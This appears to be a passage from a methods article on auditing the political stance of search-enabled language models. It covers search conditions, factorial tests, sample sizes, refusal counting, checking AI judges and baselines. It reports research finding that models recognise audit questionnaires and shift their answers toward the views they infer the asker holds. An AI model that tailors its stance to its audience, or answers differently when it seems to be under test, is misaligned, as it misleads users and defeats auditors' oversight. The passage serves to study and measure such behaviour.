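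Questionnaire items are a poor basis for a stance audit, because models appear to recognise them. Törnberg and Schimmel (2026), in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, gave six models standard political questionnaires and changed only what the user said about themselves. When the user said nothing, the models' answers were closer to those of Democrats than of Republicans on 70% to 77% of the most partisan items. That share fell to between 14% and 43% when the user claimed to be a conservative Republican, and rose to between 85% and 93% when the user claimed to be a progressive Democrat.

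The researchers also asked the models who was probably asking the questions that didn't describe the asker. In 94% of the responses, the models named someone like a researcher, pollster or academic, often because of the multiple-choice format. When asked which answer this person wanted to hear, the models chose the Democrats' preferred answer 75% of the time. Törnberg and Schimmel acknowledge that a model's account of its own reasoning may be wrong, but the shifts in its answers don't depend on that account.

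One remedy is to ask each question in a fresh chat and again after short conversations in which the user reveals left-leaning, right-leaning or mixed views. This would also capture the effect of any search terms the model picks up from those conversations.

### Closed-book, live-search and frozen-index conditions

The auditor should ask the model each question under three conditions. In the closed-book condition, search is off. In the live-search condition, the model uses its normal search tool and decides whether to search. In the frozen-index condition, it searches a fixed collection of saved pages, so the auditor can repeat a search exactly or change one part of it.

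The difference between live search and closed-book depends partly on how often the model searches. Suppose searching changes the average stance by −0.20 on the questions where a model searches. A model that searches on 14% of questions, as GPT-5.3-chat did in Amani and colleagues' test, would shift by only about −0.03 overall. One that searches on 82.5%, as Claude Sonnet 4.6 did, would shift by about −0.17. A fourth condition that requires a search on every question would show how searching changes the average stance across the whole set. Comparing answers that used search with answers that didn't would not show this, because the questions a model searches on differ in kind from those it answers without searching.

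To build the frozen index, the auditor saves the full text of every page the live searches return. The index also needs pages for queries the model might have made but didn't, including neutral queries and queries slanted each way. Otherwise, a neutral query could only find pages that the slanted queries had already found. If the unchanged frozen index and the live web give similar scores, the index is probably a fair substitute.

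In every condition, the auditor logs each stage of the search, as Xiao and Yu did, and saves copies of the pages because their text may later change.

### Changing the stages separately and together

With a frozen index, an auditor can replace the model's queries with neutral ones written in advance or shuffle the order of the results. The auditor can also supply equal numbers of documents for and against a position, or swap the publishers' names while leaving the text unchanged.

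Neutral queries are hard to write. Schultheiß, Niemann and Lewandowski (2026) examined Google and Bing results for the 2024 European election in *Bias or Balance?*. Results that indicated a political leaning tended to match left-leaning parties more closely, but the researchers warn that the wording of their queries may have influenced this. Several people with different politics should therefore write the neutral queries, and the auditor can check whether the results differ by writer.

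Suppose a model answers questions about nuclear power, and a positive score means it supports building reactors. In this invented example, the model gets the same score with the unchanged frozen index as with live search.

| Condition | Stance score | Difference from unchanged search |
|---|---|---|
| Closed-book | −0.10 | +0.20 |
| Search, unchanged | −0.30 | none |
| Neutral queries | −0.22 | +0.08 |
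| Shuffled results | −0.27 | +0.03 |
| Balanced documents | −0.12 | +0.18 |

Searching moved the score by 0.20 against nuclear power, but the three separate corrections add up to 0.29. The simplest explanation is that the causes overlap. Slanted queries shift the score largely by bringing up one-sided documents, so neutral queries and balanced documents partly correct the same problem.

If the corrections did not overlap, making all three would bring the score to −0.01, above the closed-book score. This could happen if reading documents made the model more favourable to nuclear power, whichever side the documents took. Similarly, Kim and colleagues found that retrieval moved Llama 3.1 405B towards the centre.

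Only a factorial design, which tests the changes in every combination, can distinguish these explanations. Miyazaki and Hall used one to vary the features of their invented voters, and an auditor can do the same with the stages of a search. Suppose the combined tests give these results:

| Changes made together | Stance score |
|---|---|
| Neutral queries and shuffled results | −0.20 |
| Neutral queries and balanced documents | −0.11 |
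| Shuffled results and balanced documents | −0.11 |
| All three | −0.10 |

Balancing the documents moves the score by 0.18 when the model writes its own queries and by 0.11 when the queries are already neutral. The 0.07 difference is the overlap between the effects of balancing the documents and making the queries neutral. With all three changes the score returns to −0.10, so this overlap explains why the separate effects add up to more than the total change.

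There is no single correct way to divide an overlap, but one fair rule is to average each change's contribution over every sequence in which the changes could be made. An auditor could make the three changes in six sequences, and the contribution of each change depends on which changes came before it. On average, the queries account for 0.04, the order of results for 0.02 and the documents for 0.14, which add up to exactly 0.20. Economists call this average the Shapley value. It is a convention for dividing an effect, and the combined scores are still the better guide to what a particular remedy would achieve.

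Adding the source names as a fourth change makes 16 conditions, so 600 questions would require 9,600 answers. Testing a carefully chosen half of the conditions would require only 4,800, but the auditor could not distinguish some of the combined effects.

### More questions or more repeats

Answers vary because questions differ and because a model may answer the same question differently each time. If B is the variance between questions, W the variance between repeated answers to one question, n the number of questions and m the number of runs of each, the standard error of the average stance is

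SE = √(B/n + W/(n·m))

The true average usually lies within about two standard errors of the measured one. With B = 0.4 and W = 0.3, the formula gives:

| Design | Total answers | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 200 questions, once each | 200 | 0.059 |
| 200 questions, five times each | 1,000 | 0.048 |
| 600 questions, once each | 600 | 0.034 |

Asking 600 questions once is cheaper and more precise than asking 200 questions five times. Repeats reduce only the second term, so even unlimited repeats of the 200 questions would leave a standard error of 0.045. With only 30 questions, as in the Post's test, the standard error would be 0.15 for one run.

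The questions also need to cover many topics. If a model treats ten questions about reactor safety in much the same way, those questions provide less information than ten on separate topics, and the formula will make the audit look more precise than it is.

Repeats matter more when the auditor compares two conditions. If the same questions appear in both, a question that always produces an anti-nuclear answer does so in each, and its general lean cancels out. The standard error of the difference is

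SE = √((D + 2W/m)/n)

where D is the variance in how strongly the change affects different questions. If D is 0.05, asking 200 questions once in each condition gives a standard error of 0.057, and five runs cut it to 0.029. The order effect of 0.03 in the example would still be hard to tell from chance. For it to be twice its standard error, the auditor would need about 2,900 questions asked once, or 760 asked five times.

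Adding new questions is more efficient than repeating old ones when the new questions are easy to prepare. In a frozen index they often aren't, because each may need its own labelled pages. The auditor also needs repeats when the set of questions is fixed, such as the official questions in a referendum, or when measuring how often two users would get different answers to the same question.

### Counting refusals

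An audit should report outright refusals separately from answers that take no position, because refusal rates depend heavily on what counts as a refusal. Anthropic found that Claude Opus 4.1 refused 5% of requests and Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 3%. In Timoneda's experiment, the newer Claude Opus 4.8 refused 92% of the time on questions about abortion. The models and questions differ, but Timoneda also counted answers that take no position as refusals.

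An audit should also report both rates for each kind of user and each search condition. On abortion, Claude took a position in 35% of its answers to strongly conservative users and about 3% of its answers to everyone else. DeepSeek V4 Flash refused 76% of the time, and scoring those refusals as 5 on a scale from 0 (illegal in all cases) to 10 (legal in all cases) made it look moderate. When it did answer, its average was 0.1 for strongly conservative users and 8.2 for strongly liberal ones.

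Timoneda also replaced every refusal with whichever extreme score most weakened the finding. The finding that GPT-5.5 tends to mirror its users on abortion still held, but the same finding for most of the other models did not. A comparison of closed-book and live-search answers needs the same check.

### Checking the judge

An auditor with thousands of answers will probably need an AI judge to label them. Agreement between judges is reassuring but doesn't prove they are right, since two models could agree partly because they share the same mistakes. Timoneda's two judges, from OpenAI and Anthropic, agreed in 93.9% of cases. A human coder also scored a sample of the answers, and 78% of those scores were within one point of the judges' on the 0-to-10 scale. Anthropic found that GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 agreed on even-handedness 92% of the time, compared with 85% for human raters in a similar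 test.

Judge models can also interpret the same instructions differently. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, GPT-5 sometimes rated a pair of answers as even-handed when one of them only acknowledged that the issue was complex. Claude rated such pairs as not even-handed. The two judges differed most on Llama 4's answers, so the choice of judge affected some models' scores more than others'.

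Small errors matter if they favour one side. If half of a model's answers are neutral, and the judge labels 10% of those as "for" but none as "against", the stance score rises by 0.05. If the judge makes this mistake only on answers with citations, the audit will find an effect of search that doesn't exist. People should therefore check a random sample from every condition, without knowing which model or condition produced each answer.

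The human panel should include people with different political views. Harrison (2025), writing for Stanford's business school, describes a study in which both Republicans and Democrats perceived a left-leaning bias in models' answers. Agreement across parties makes it harder to dismiss a result as partisan. Raters should judge what position an answer takes separately from whether it treats both sides fairly, because identifying a stance is different from perceiving a slant.

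### Testing the public product, and testing it again

The factorial test has to run through an API or the auditor's own software, because the public website doesn't let anyone replace a model's queries. Jiang and colleagues found that the website and the API can draw on different sources, so the auditor should also send an unmodified sample of the questions to the website over the same few days. If the website scores −0.15 where the API scores −0.30, the breakdown of the API's result doesn't explain what users see.

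*We Need Ongoing Monitoring of AI and Political Information* (Metaxa and Engler, 2026) describes two further differences between a model and a product. Companies add filters that can alter or block a request, and chatbots increasingly remember facts about their users. An audit can use a new account with memory off as a clean baseline, and accounts with an established history to see what regular users get.

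Metaxa and Engler mainly argue that one-off audits aren't enough. Their monitoring system sends the same queries to models every week. In September 2025, while the Texas legislature debated a bill on abortion medication, they saw GPT-5 refuse more questions about abortion, then return to its earlier rate a week later. They can't show that the debate caused this. But anyone who audited the model only that week would have reported the higher rate as normal.

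For every answer, the auditor should record the date and time, the request's location, the language, the exact model or product, the account's settings and the search tool. The auditor should also mix the conditions in random order. If all the closed-book questions run in one week and all the live searches in the next, breaking news or a model update could look like an effect of search.

### Unbiased compared with what?

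A stance score of −0.30 shows which way a model leans, but an auditor needs a baseline to call the model biased. *Understanding political bias and information transparency in the age of AI* argues that efforts to evaluate AI bias focus too much on theoretical ideals. An auditor can partly avoid this problem by comparing the same score with several baselines. Here is the invented live-search result again, with invented values for the baselines.

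| Baseline | Baseline score | Live search minus baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Equal sides | 0.00 | −0.30 |
| Public opinion | +0.20 | −0.50 |
| Expert evidence | +0.10 | −0.40 |
| Supply of pages | −0.35 | +0.05 |
| Closed-book answer | −0.10 | −0.20 |

The model leans against nuclear power under four of the baselines and slightly towards it under the fifth. An auditor who chose the baseline after seeing the results could reach either conclusion. Timoneda fixed targets in advance and varied them by topic, using a neutral range for abortion and the scientific consensus for climate change.

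Treating both sides equally is the simplest standard, and it requires no polls or experts. Like a quota of documents for each side, it suits questions about values, where a company has no obvious right to choose a side for its users. But it is hard to decide which questions have two sides that deserve equal treatment. Gemini 3.1 Pro was the only model in the Post's test to offer an argument for conquering territory, and The Decoder points out that balance on some topics would conflict with scientific consensus or human rights. The standard also doesn't fit a question with five serious options.

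Public opinion is measurable and gives the standard some democratic legitimacy. GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro both argued against the death penalty, which most Americans have supported for decades. Under a baseline of equal sides, that would count the same as arguing for an unpopular policy. But the auditor must choose whose opinion counts, since a health care position that is left-wing in the United States may be mainstream in Canada. Majorities can also be wrong about facts.

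A model's average stance can also be close to the public's even when the two distributions differ widely. Suppose 50% of the public supports new reactors, 20% is neutral and 30% is opposed, for an average of +0.20. A model that is always neutral scores 0, which is only 0.20 away, but just 20% of the public shares its stance. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation Must Move Beyond Factual Grounding to Represent Diverse Opinions* (Agrawal, Nakkiran and colleagues, 2026) compares whole distributions using the Wasserstein distance, the least total movement needed to turn one distribution into the other. Here it is 0.80, because 80% of the public would have to move one step to become neutral.

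Agrawal and colleagues argue that a system should preserve the spread of views when a question asks for opinions, and settle on one answer when it asks for a fact. Their system chose documents whose range of sentiment was 18% to 48% closer to that of its whole collection. However, they treat the collection as a sample of the public. Their collections were hotel reviews and posts from a forum for online sellers, and the people who write these often differ from those who don't. On the sellers' forum, the retrieved posts also covered fewer sizes of business than before.

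Expert evidence is the best baseline for factual claims, such as how often reactors have serious accidents. Reporting that evidence accurately can make a model look partisan when one party rejects it, as in the LessWrong post's example of tariffs, but the auditor should not count this against the model. Experts have no special authority over values, so the auditor would need to score the factual claims and the recommendation separately. Where experts disagree, the auditor would also need to justify the choice of experts.

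Comparing search results with the supply of matching pages, the baseline used to measure ranking bias, can help show where a lean enters. Outsiders need a substitute for a full list of those pages. Damião and colleagues describe an early one by Mowshowitz and Kawaguchi, who combined the results of several search engines and measured how far each engine departed from the average. This method would miss a lean the engines share. Using supply as a standard of fairness also favours whichever side publishes the most.

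The closed-book answer is the right comparison for measuring what search adds, because the model and the questions stay the same. But it is a poor definition of neutrality, because in the example the model leans against nuclear power before it searches, and its information may be out of date. If the model searches and finds that a new reactor opened on time and under budget, a change in its stance could mean that search is working as it should.
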